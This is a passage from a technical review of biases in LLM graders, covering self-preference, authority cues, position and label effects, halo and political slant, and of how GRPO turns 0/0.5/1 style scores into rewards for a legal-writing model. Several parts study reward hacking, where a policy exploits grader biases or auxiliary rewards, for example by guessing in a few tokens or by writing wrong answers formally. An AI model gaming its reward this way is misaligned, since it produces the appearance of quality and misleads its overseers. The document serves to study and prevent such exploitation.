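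A limit on emotional expressions per page, as in the rewritten criteria, should prevent the dilution. Developers can check this with the padding test in *BabelJudge* (2026), which makes an answer longer and worse by repeating some of its sentences. Because the test repeats whole sentences, it works in Chinese as well as English.

There is less evidence on formatting. Headings and lists make a text look organised, which could lead a grader to score it as more formal. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) corrected the scores of one open model, QwQ-32B, for its sensitivity to formatting. It gives the correlation between the corrected and original results as 81% in one place and 88% in another, but neither figure measures how far a list or heading raises a score. The correction also reduced the spread of the scores, which would make no difference under GRPO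 if every score in a group shrank by the same factor.

It is simpler to have a program remove the formatting before the grader receives the text. A separate rule can check the layout, as Hu and colleagues' format reward does.

### A preference for familiar prose

Graders often favour their own writing and that of related models. One likely reason is that a model can predict text from its own family more easily.

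This bias is hard to measure because a model's own family may simply write better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, solved the problem by keeping the writer fixed and changing the grader. Four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared one another's answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. For each family *f*, the bias is:

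$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Here *P(j, f)* is the average support that grader *j* gives to answers from family *f*, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Qwen's grader gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three graders gave them 0.544, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lifts for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Qwen and Yi both had a lift of 7.6 points on the corrected measure. Simply comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

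On average, graders gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference in their statistical model, the graders' preference for their own family's answers shrank by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

Those models are old, and they graded answers in pairs, which makes the bias worse. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found far less self-preference, though still some, when graders scored answers separately than when they compared them. On medical chats with yes-or-no criteria, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of graders did, after allowing for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself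 10.9 extra points, while the two Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, which suggests it may also be strong when grading style. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more closely related to whether a grader could recognise its own writing than to how predictable the text was, which fits poorly with Awuni and colleagues' results.

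Some of the older evidence for self-preference has not held up. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that graders make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. When they allowed for this, only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, because the answers were better.

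Several remedies have had disappointing results:

- Hiding the writer's identity did little in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Revealing the identity actually reduced self-preference slightly, by about 8%.
- Long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning when graders checked whether answers followed instructions.
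- Replacing two words with synonyms made graders less likely to recognise and prefer their own wrong answers in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). This is a poor choice for a style grader, because a synonym can change the formality of a sentence.
- A majority vote of five graders from different families reduced the bias in Pombal and colleagues' tests without removing it. The quality of the graders mattered more than the variety of families. Five graders also need five times as many gradings.

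GRPO compares answers from the same policy, so a bonus that the grader gives equally to all answers from its own model family cancels out. The grader may still give higher scores to answers that read more like its own prose, and training would then reinforce them. To test for this, developers can have two models, one from the grader's family, paraphrase the same answers. If a grader from a third family scores both sets equally but the training grader scores its own family's paraphrases higher, the difference is probably bias.

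### Confident and authoritative wording

The sentence about reviewing for neutrality is based on a weakness that Xu, Li and colleagues observed. When they appended a statement that the response had been carefully revised and professionally refined, the average score on Llama-3.1-8B rose by about 0.78 points on the ten-point scale, far more than with any other favourable cue. That equals 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move about 17% of texts up one level on a three-level scale.

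Authoritative details had less effect. Adding a plausible academic citation changed the average score by 0.02 points, and adding a few neutral, scholarly terms raised it by 0.17. The graders were judging the quality of answers, to which scholarly terms are irrelevant. A style grader might reward these terms more because they resemble what its criteria describe, but it should do so only if they make the text more precise, rather than just more conventional.

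Favourable cues seem to have little effect on stronger graders. Five such cues raised GPT-4.1's score by an average of 0.02 points, an increase indistinguishable from zero. If one of the five, the claim of careful revision, had caused the whole increase, it would have added about 0.1 points. Unfavourable cues still lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points on average. Asking graders to be stricter or to reason first did not remove this imbalance.

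Xu, Li and colleagues could reverse the bias in open models by changing the models' activations as they read the text. They present this as a way to study the cause, not as a remedy, and developers cannot do it with a grader they can use only through an API. It is more practical to delete self-praise from the answers, or to tell the grader to ignore it and then rerun the test.

None of the seven cues isolates confident wording. For a legal answer, a test of confident wording has to use undisputed facts. "The landlord clearly acted too late" may be an unsupported opinion, so a lower neutrality score could be right. "It is clear that the tenant reported the defect on 4 January" only adds words to "The tenant reported the defect on 4 January", so both should get the same neutrality score.

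### The order and labels of the levels

A grader that scores texts one at a time can't favour the first of two answers, but it could favour a position in the list of levels it chooses from. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade stories, summaries and chat answers, and rotated the order of the levels. Each level appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased grader would choose every position equally often.

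With five levels, a grader with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

Position bias was fairly low when graders chose among three levels. The researchers measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a grader chooses all positions equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same one. With three levels, it ranged from 0.025 to 0.066. A grader would get roughly the top value if it chose one position 37% of the time, another 33% and the third 30%. Five of the six graders had their lowest bias with three or five levels, and bias was often higher with two.

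Even a small average bias can change which answer ranks first. When the researchers replaced a fixed order with an average over all rotations, the top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes are ordinary instability between answers with close scores. GRPO also ranks answers to the same prompt, so a style grader should be tested the same way.

Rewording the prompt helped less than using examples:

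| Change to the prompt | Strength of the bias (original prompt = 1) |
|---|---|
| Describe the levels in running prose | 1.21 |
| Tell the grader to ignore their order | 0.99 |
| Show the grader its first score and ask again | 0.94 |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Add worked examples for both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

The other remedy is to average the grades from several orders of the scale's levels. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, while grading ten times in the same order gave only 8%. For a three-level scale, three orders are enough to put each level in each position once. This triples the number of gradings, so developers may prefer to use it for testing and rely on examples during training.

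When a prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria can also affect them. In Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues' tests, moving a criterion to another place in the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Grading formality, neutral wording and balance in separate calls avoids this problem.

The numbers attached to the levels can matter too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that the lowest number meant the best text, then converted the scores back. A grader that follows the descriptions should give the same result either way. To allow for noise, they compared agreement after the reversal with agreement between two ordinary gradings:

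$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

On summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched its earlier scores 97.7% of the time without the reversal and 80.8% with it, so Δ was 0.169. GPT-5.4 matched its earlier scores about as often with the reversal (81.9%), but its Δ was only 0.042 because its rate without the reversal was lower (86.2%). Across seven graders and five sets of tasks, Δ exceeded 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations.

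These figures probably overstate the problem for a normal scale. For most people and in most training texts, a higher number means better, so some graders may simply have scored as if the scale were not reversed. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from both directions, which preserved agreement with people. On a three-level scale, averaging would also add two scores, 0.25 and 0.75, for texts whose two gradings differ by one level.

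Developers could replace the numbers with words such as "formal" and convert the words to scores afterwards, but they would need to test this separately. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how to vary the labels, the order of the levels and the score attached to a reference answer. The reference score is worth testing when the prompt includes anchor examples, because a single example marked 0.5 might lead the grader to give other texts scores closer to 0.5.

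### When good content lifts the style score

The halo effect could lead the grader to score an answer with excellent legal reasoning as better written than it is. This does less damage in training than most biases, since it rewards answers that are good in another way. But it hides faults in style, and it counts legal quality twice if the primary reward already covers it.

Scoring each quality in a separate call reduces the halo effect, as Sunkavalli found with essays. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether graders are more prone to the effect than people. An initial comparison suggested that they might be, but when Sunkavalli repeated it with graders and people scoring the same essays for the same qualities, the typical grader showed less of the effect than either of the two trained people. The size of the effect also varied greatly with the method of calculation.

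These results don't show whether good content raises style scores, because a correlation between two scores could arise whichever one affects the other. Developers could check this with the one-feature test by taking 100 answers, replacing a correct statute or deadline in each with a wrong one, and leaving the rest of the wording alone. If the formality scores fall, the legal content is affecting them. The legal style grader is given only the response, which probably limits how much it can judge the content.

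Scoring each criterion in a separate call is the best-supported remedy for the halo effect, though a call that scores only formality still includes the whole answer. If the effect remains, the prompt can include an example answer that is legally wrong but perfectly formal, with a score of 1.

### Tone as a shortcut in reward models

The halo effect can also work in reverse, with an appealing tone raising the score for content. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) studied this in reward models trained on human preferences, in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer or more agreeable, the reward model may learn to score those features, which they call shortcuts, instead of quality.

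In their tests, the scores of a standard reward model were strongly correlated with length, and to a lesser extent with tone and flattery. They then trained another model with a penalty that grows with the squared correlation between its scores and each shortcut:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Here *r* is the reward and *Φⱼ* is a measurement of shortcut *j*, such as the number of characters. A second term discouraged the model from relying on differences in these features when it ranked a pair. The correlations fell to nearly zero. The model's accuracy was 71.0% on RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, compared with 70.1% for the best competing model.

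A formal tone differs from the agreeable, positive and negative tones that Ye and colleagues describe, but it could plausibly become a shortcut in the same way if people tend to prefer formal answers in the training data. This needs no correction in a style reward, where formality is the goal. However, a primary reward model that scores legal reasoning might also give formal answers extra credit. Developers can test for this by rewriting casual answers in formal language without changing the argument and checking whether the legal reasoning score rises. If it does, the policy receives credit for formality twice.

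The penalty works only while a model is being trained, so it can't correct a prompted grader. The same correlations are still useful for monitoring, because a program can calculate them from the grader's scores and a few measured features.

### Dialects and languages

None of the bias studies above varied dialect or compared native with non-native writers, so they don't show whether formality scores penalise people who write in dialect or non-native writers. The closest evidence is GPT-5's exaggerated reaction to unconventional spelling in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*. Writers often use such spelling to represent dialect, and learners produce it by accident, so a similar reaction could affect both groups' scores.

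Information about the writer can affect a score. Xu, Li and colleagues added notes that attributed answers to members of different social groups. A note calling the author, for example, "an extremist" lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.94 points on average, and even favourable descriptions lowered them by about 0.19. A style grader doesn't need this information, so developers should leave it out.

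In legal answers, dialect is most likely to appear in quotations. If a witness said "I never had no heating all January", an accurate answer may quote those words, and it should get the same formality score as it would with a quotation in standard English. The tests should also cover regional standards, since a phrase like "Do the needful" is ordinary in formal Indian correspondence but sounds odd to many British readers. People who know the variety should write both versions, because a language model's imitation may contain features that no speaker would use.

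A grader's agreement with people can vary by language. In *A Universal Vibe?*, GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings matched people's much better in German and English than in Hebrew and Russian. Severity also varied in Sunkavalli's audit, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of 12 graders on Portuguese essays but the sixth harshest of 11 on English ones. Llama 3.3 scored the Portuguese essays 3% of the scale above the human scores and the English ones 19% below. The two collections also had different criteria and human raters, so language may not be the main cause.

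If the grader is harsher in one language than in another, the difference cancels out under GRPO as long as every answer in a group is in the same language. If the policy sometimes switches language, answers in the more leniently graded language gain an advantage. A rule that checks the language of the answer would prevent this. The rule would not help if the grader can't tell formal from informal Chinese. Only comparing its grades with the judgments of Chinese readers can reveal that problem.

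### Political slant and omissions

A neutrality grader may be stricter with one political side than the other. To test this, developers can write pairs of answers that swap the political cause. One answer might describe "so-called activists" who blocked a road to protest against an oil pipeline, and the other might describe "so-called activists" who blocked a road to protest against an abortion clinic. Everything else is identical, including the legal analysis, so the grader should deduct the same amount from both for the loaded phrase.

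Suppose the grader gives both versions the same level in 88 of 100 pairs, and is harsher on the pipeline version in two and on the clinic version in ten. An unbiased grader would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. That justifies testing more pairs, but developers should vary the topics, because the difference might come from abortion or oil specifically rather than from political direction in general.

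A grader that gives lower scores to all answers about abortion does little harm in training. The harm comes when answers to the same question lean in different directions and the grader penalizes loaded language from one side less than from the other. The policy then learns to slant its answers toward the favored side, and its neutrality score rises as it does so.

The studies in this section did not test for political bias, so its size cannot be estimated from them. When a language model grades a political test of a chatbot, an even-handed result may mean that the chatbot is balanced or that the grader shares its slant. Telling these apart would require people with different political views to score a sample of the same answers.

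Slant by omission needs a different test, because the score should change when a response leaves out a material fact. *BabelJudge* includes an edit that drops the last sentences of a response. This tests whether a grader notices missing information, but not whether it matters to the grader which side the information supported. For legal answers, developers can delete one material fact at a time. In the rent case, one version would omit the tenant's two reports, and another would omit that the landlord arranged and paid for the repair.

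If the balance score stays the same after both deletions, the grader is not detecting omissions, which is likely when it has no case file. If the score falls only when the landlord's fact, the repair, is deleted, the grader may favour the landlord, or the repair may matter more to the case. Lawyers should therefore first rate how important each deleted fact is, and developers should compare only deletions of facts with similar ratings.

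## Turning the scores 0, 0.5 and 1 into a training reward

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the question about the withheld rent, and the grader scores the style of each one. GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| Style scores in the group | Answers scoring 1 | Answers scoring 0.5 | Answers scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s | 0 | – | – |
| Seven 1s, one 0.5 | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |
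| Seven 1s, one 0 | +0.38 | – | −2.65 |
| Four 1s, four 0.5s | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| Five 1s, two 0.5s, one 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

If all eight answers in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about style from them. If seven answers score 1 and one scores 0.5, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Replacing the 0.5 with a 0 doubles both that answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation. The advantages therefore stay the same, and training discourages an answer with one emotional aside as strongly as it would discourage a rant.

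The same thing happens in every group with only two different scores. If *m* of the *n* answers have the lower score, the advantages are:

$$A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{high}} = +\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}$$

The scores themselves don't appear in either formula. Some training programs calculate the standard deviation with *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which changes −2.65 to −2.47, but the pattern stays the same.

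The middle level therefore matters only when all three scores occur in a group, or when the developers add another reward. In the last row of the table, the two answers with minor slips get −0.71. If the grader could only pass or fail answers and failed these two, they would get −1.29, the same as the worst answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics, with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The partly correct solution gets −0.30 and the wrong one −1.51.

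Groups with all three scores may be uncommon. In the earlier example of 100 legal answers, the grader gave 83% a 1, 14% a 0.5 and 3% a 0. If the scores within a group were independent, all eight scores would be the same in 23% of groups of eight, 63% would contain two different scores and 14% would contain all three. A yes-or-no grader that passed only the answers scoring 1 would therefore produce the same advantages in about 86% of groups. Real groups probably tie more often, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another.

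### How severity creates and removes ties

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to plan solutions to problems, proves that a uniform shift in how harshly the grader scores cancels out within a group.

On a three-level scale, though, a harsher grader can't lower every score by 0.1. It can only demand more before it gives a 1, and some answers drop a level while others stay where they are. Imagine that the true quality of eight answers is 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, and that all of them deserve at least 0.5. Four graders agree on this ranking but differ in severity:

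| Quality needed for a 1 | Scores | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Eight 1s | None |
| 0.70 | Seven 1s, one 0.5 | Strongly discourages the worst answer |
| 0.86 | Four 1s, four 0.5s | Favours the better half |
| 0.97 | Eight 0.5s | None |

The most lenient and the harshest graders provide equally little training signal, because each gives nearly every answer the same score. A grader is most useful when the line between two scores falls near the middle of the policy's current answers, so the best severity changes as the policy improves. A lenient grader stops providing a signal early because every answer soon scores 1. Switching to a grading model with a different severity during a run could also turn the style signal on or off, even if both models rank the answers identically.

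### One wrong grade in a good group

Noise does the most damage when nearly every answer is good. In the example of 100 legal answers, people scored 80 of them 1, and the grader gave 6 of those a 0.5, an error rate of 7.5%. If such errors are independent, 46% of groups with eight good answers will contain at least one wrong 0.5. Most of those groups will contain just one, and that answer will get −2.65 even though it is good.

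Although random errors mostly cancel out over many groups, they make up a growing share of the signal as the policy improves. At first, 17 of the 100 answers score below 1, and 6 of those 17 (35%) are good answers. If training reduced the flawed answers from 20% to 5% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, about 72% of the answers scoring below 1 would be good. This is a reason to stop using the style reward once most answers score 1, as Hu and colleagues do when an auxiliary reward no longer helps.

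Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out groups whose answers all received the same reward. This saves computation, but if nearly all the answers are good, many of the remaining groups contain different rewards only because of a grading error.

Researchers disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is optimistic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that an earlier study's results looked reassuring mainly because some of the reference answers it treated as wrong were correct. With references that were actually wrong, neither adaptive clipping, which adjusts the limit on each update, nor dynamic sampling, as used in DAPO, did better than ordinary GRPO.

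A wrong reference answer causes the same mistake every time the question comes up, so it is closer to bias than to noise. The legal style grader has no reference answer, so the pessimistic result applies mainly to its repeated mistakes, such as always penalising a statutory use of "cruel".

If developers know how often a yes-or-no grader makes mistakes, they can partly correct the rewards for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming from such a correction. The usual correction subtracts one constant from the rewards and divides by another, but GRPO's normalisation cancels both, so the paper's method also adjusts for the effect of noise on the standard deviation. A three-level grader would need a correction for each way of confusing two levels, and estimating these would take many more than 100 human-labelled answers.

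### Graded or yes-or-no rewards

The most relevant training experiment, in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. It used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question. A grader checked each answer against criteria written for that question. A stronger model then scored the trained Qwen models on four tests.

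Graded scores led to the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two training graders, GPT-OSS-20B, they did better in seven of eight, and the largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589. With the weaker grader, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, they did better in only three of eight. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

With GPT-OSS-20B, the graded scores agreed with the majority vote of three stronger models less often than yes-or-no verdicts did. But they produced fewer tied pairs in all eight training settings and fewer completely tied groups in seven. Zhang and colleagues think these finer distinctions explain the better policies, which seems plausible. However, an 11-step scale breaks many more ties than a three-step one, so the result only weakly supports adding a single middle level.

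Replacing a yes-or-no reward with a graded one made almost no difference in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with tools. The yes-or-no reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and the graded one gave partial credit for shared words. The models averaged 48.0 and 48.2 on five tests. The experiment used neither a grader nor GRPO, so it provides little evidence about ties.

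Two other papers reach opposite conclusions about the 0, 0.5 and 1 scale. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) started with this scale but switched to yes-or-no verdicts after strong graders agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied" (0.5) than on the other two levels.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends keeping at least three levels because they reveal changes that pass-or-fail verdicts hide. If a policy's answers get worse without crossing the pass mark, the pass rate stays the same, but some answers may drop from 0.5 to 0. Cole simulated 14 shifts of this general kind in the scores of a grader for mathematics and science answers, and all 14 were visible only when the grader used three levels instead of two. Cole constructed these cases and did not find a perfectly hidden change arising in ordinary training. The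 third level benefits people monitoring the run, not the policy. More levels wouldn't reveal a flattering tone that raised the scores on all criteria together, because genuine improvement would raise them in the same way.

None of these studies compared two score levels with three as a reward for style. Judging by the arithmetic, the difference is probably small for style alone. Keeping the middle level has little downside, because developers can convert a 0.5 to a pass or fail later but can't recover it from a pass-or-fail score.

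### Averaging several grades

A fine scale still produces ties if the grader uses only a few of its scores. Landesberg's grader gave only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so at least two of the four answers tied for the best score on 99% of prompts. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of grading research ideas, found that graders limited to whole numbers often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs.

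Averaging repeated grades can separate a clean answer from one with a small slip. Suppose the grader gives the clean answer 1 on 90% of gradings and the answer with the slip 1 on 60%, and gives 0.5 the rest of the time. Over many gradings, the clean answer averages about 0.95 and the other about 0.8.

| Result | One grade per answer | Mean of eight grades |
|---|---|---|
| The clean answer scores higher | 36% | 88% |
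| They tie | 58% | 8% |
| The answer with the slip scores higher | 6% | 4% |

*IRPM* (2026) trains graders that score one answer at a time. One of them tied on 8.2% of pairs, and averaging eight scores substantially reduced the ties. Averaging improves the ranking when answers really differ, but under GRPO it causes a problem when they don't. If all eight answers in a group are equally clean, they all get the same score 43% of the time when each is graded once, but only about 0.2% of the time when each score is the average of eight grades. The averages differ by tiny, meaningless amounts, which GRPO then magnifies.

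Grading each answer eight times also takes a lot of compute, since 512 answers need 4,096 gradings per training step. An option that takes less is to grade an answer again only when its score is the lowest in the group and no other answer shares that score. Saha and colleagues' method follows the same principle, using extra gradings where they reduce uncertainty most. Regrading this way would catch many random errors, but not a bias that the grader repeats every time.

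A single call can sometimes provide an average too. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and developers can use these as weights:

$$\bar{s} = 0 \cdot p_0 + 0.5 \cdot p_{0.5} + 1 \cdot p_1$$

If a grader assigns the scores 0, 0.5 and 1 probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 for one answer, and 0, 0.05 and 0.95 for another, the probability-weighted scores are 0.75 and 0.975. Taking the most likely score would give both answers a 1. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that the most likely score can hide differences that the weighted average preserves.

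*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared the two methods using a large Qwen model. The weighted average scored 0.744 on RewardBench 2, a test of choosing good answers, while the most likely score got 0.698. The weighted average also agreed with people slightly more often (62.7% against 60.4%), but its rank correlation with their judgments was slightly lower (0.67 against 0.70). These tests used general chat answers.

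The grader's token probabilities may not reflect its real uncertainty. When Landesberg compared ways to measure GPT-5's confidence in choosing between two answers, the average calibration error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 when the model stated a probability in words. If the grader reasons at length before scoring, the token probabilities also depend on that one line of reasoning, which may have already settled the verdict. Asking for the score before the explanation avoids this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, that order also produced the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings. Some companies don't provide token probabilities, so users of their models have to grade repeatedly or ask for stated probabilities.

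### Training a reward model on pairs

Cai and colleagues trained their reward model to break the ties that scores based on written criteria often produce. Some of its training pairs contain two strong answers with slightly different scores, and others contain answers from clearly different levels. For a better answer *y⁺* and a worse one *y⁻*, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big)$$

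where *σ* is a function that converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability. The reward model learns to score *y⁺* above *y⁻*, and because its scores are continuous, it can also rank answers that originally tied.

This matters more for the parts of their system that use a grader, since their style rules rarely tie. When the reward model chose the best of five answers for coverage of legal elements, the average result was 66.32, compared with 60.27 when the choice was based on the grader's scores. However, a general-purpose reward model without their legal training data reached 68.04, so the legal criteria may not explain the improvement.

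With a three-level style grader, the two answers in each training pair would need different scores. The reward model could learn that an answer with two slips is worse than one with none, but it would have to infer where an answer with one slip ranks. It would also copy the grader's biases. Because continuous scores almost never tie, eight equally good answers would again receive full-size advantages for trivial differences.

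### Adding style to the task reward

A legal model has to get the law right as well as write well, so developers combine the style reward with a primary reward for the task. When style is the active auxiliary reward, Hu and colleagues add it at full weight. If the task score also runs from 0 to 1, one step in style counts for as much as half of the task scale. An answer that scores 0.70 on the task and 1 on style totals 1.70, so it beats an answer that scores 0.80 on the task and 0.5 on style, which totals 1.30.

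The paper's results suggest that adding all the auxiliary rewards at once achieves little. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 0.7667 on a Chinese legal benchmark. Training on the primary reward alone raised this to 0.7684, and training with all six auxiliary rewards as well gave 0.7671. That difference of 0.0013 is too small to show that the auxiliary rewards did harm, since changing only their order in another experiment moved the average by up to 0.0064. The full method, which uses one auxiliary reward at a time, reached 0.7786. These figures don't isolate the effect of the style reward.

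There are several ways to give the task priority. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has a task score of 0.80 and a style score of 0.5, and the other seven have 0.70 and 1:

| Rule | Reward of the 0.80 answer | Reward of the others | Advantage of the 0.80 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task + style | 1.30 | 1.70 | −2.65 |
| Task + 0.1 × style | 0.85 | 0.80 | +2.65 |
| Normalise task and style separately, then add | – | – | 0 |
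| Add style only if the task score is at least 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.70 | +2.65 |
| Task × (1 + style)/2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −2.65 |

Any style weight below 0.2 puts the better legal answer first in this group, but the weight cancels out when all eight answers have the same task score. If every answer to a hard question is completely wrong, a lone answer with the best style gets +2.65 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01, and the policy learns to write wrong answers more formally.

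*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) observed this effect in models trained as agents. Training collapsed when a reward for predictions was added at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. Unlike the legal-writing setup, this one normalises rewards over every step of a task, but the weight cancels for the same reason.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules on mathematics problems. The auxiliary reward went either to answers under 200 tokens or, to imitate a faulty checker, to negative final answers. The table shows the share of problems that the trained models solved in at least one of four attempts.

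| Rule | Short answers, 4B model | Short answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Auxiliary reward only for correct answers | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

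When the auxiliary reward was for short answers, equal weights trained both models to skip the reasoning and guess in about nine tokens. A weight of 0.1 was safe in one of the four cases and disastrous in the other three. Giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers was the only rule that worked in every case, and it still shortened the 4B model's answers by 44%.

A style reward would probably damage legal reasoning less than a reward for extreme brevity damages mathematics, because style conflicts less with the task. But a short, formal reply that decides nothing could also score 1 for style, and it is far easier to write than a correct judgment.

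Separate normalisation did better in *GDPO*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026). Their method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and normalises the sum again across the whole batch. An answer that wins on two rewards then gets a larger advantage than one that wins on only one, a difference that ordinary GRPO can erase. They trained a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it solved 50.2% of problems with summed rewards and 53.1% with separate normalisation. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, the figures rose to 53.3% and 57.7% respectively. Only the last figure was above the original model's 55.4%.

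Under ordinary GRPO, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 again had little effect, changing the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 0.4 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing the weight had a more predictable effect.

Normalising the style score separately can make matters worse when the style scores are nearly tied, because it turns one minor slip into a style advantage of −2.65, which is then added to the task's advantage. In the group of eight legal answers, this exactly cancels the better answer's lead. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can get a negative advantage once developers add auxiliary rewards.

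Rewarding style only when an answer is correct requires a definition of "correct", which is hard to choose when the task score is a value like 0.70. In the example, a fixed threshold of 0.75 works, but 0.65 would fail because all eight answers would receive the style reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), thresholds on a continuous reward lowered task performance and made answers too short. Multiplying the rewards controlled length without this loss.

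Multiplication also has a limit that is easy to miss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to training, describes a search agent whose auxiliary rewards are multiplied by a factor that grows with the task score *F₁*:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot (\text{auxiliary rewards})$$

The formula gives completely wrong answers nothing, but it can still reward a less correct answer more than a more correct one. The 0.80 answer gets about 1.08, while the 0.70 answers get about 1.17. The guide's conclusion that improving the auxiliary rewards can no longer come at the expense of correctness is therefore true for completely wrong answers but not for partly correct ones.

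Multiplying by a small style bonus avoids both problems in the example:

$$R = \text{task} \times (1 + 0.1 \times \text{style})$$

The better legal answer now gets 0.84 and the others get 0.77, while a completely wrong answer gets 0 no matter how well it is written. Any bonus below about 0.33 would keep this order. Developers can choose the value by deciding how large a difference in task score better style should be able to outweigh.

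The formula doesn't help when all eight answers have the same task score above zero. Style then decides every advantage, and a single wrong 0.5 still gives an answer an advantage of −2.65. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would make that penalty smaller and proportional to the bonus. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to call software tools, none of its outputs followed the required format, so the change needs a trial run first.

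## How a policy in training exploits the grader

Every formula that turns grades into a reward passes the grader's biases on to the policy. It is hard to prove which bias a policy has exploited, because real graders have many at once and nobody can observe true quality. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting their own biases in the grader and recording how the policy responded.

### Planting a known bias

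In these experiments one grader scored each answer against ordinary criteria, and a second grader checked it for a single irrelevant feature. The policy trained on the sum:

$$R = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here *b* is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and both graders used a larger model from the same family. The four features were certain words, self-praise, a fixed layout, and a tone marked by phrases of blessing. There were eight runs, one on instruction following and one on health questions for each feature.

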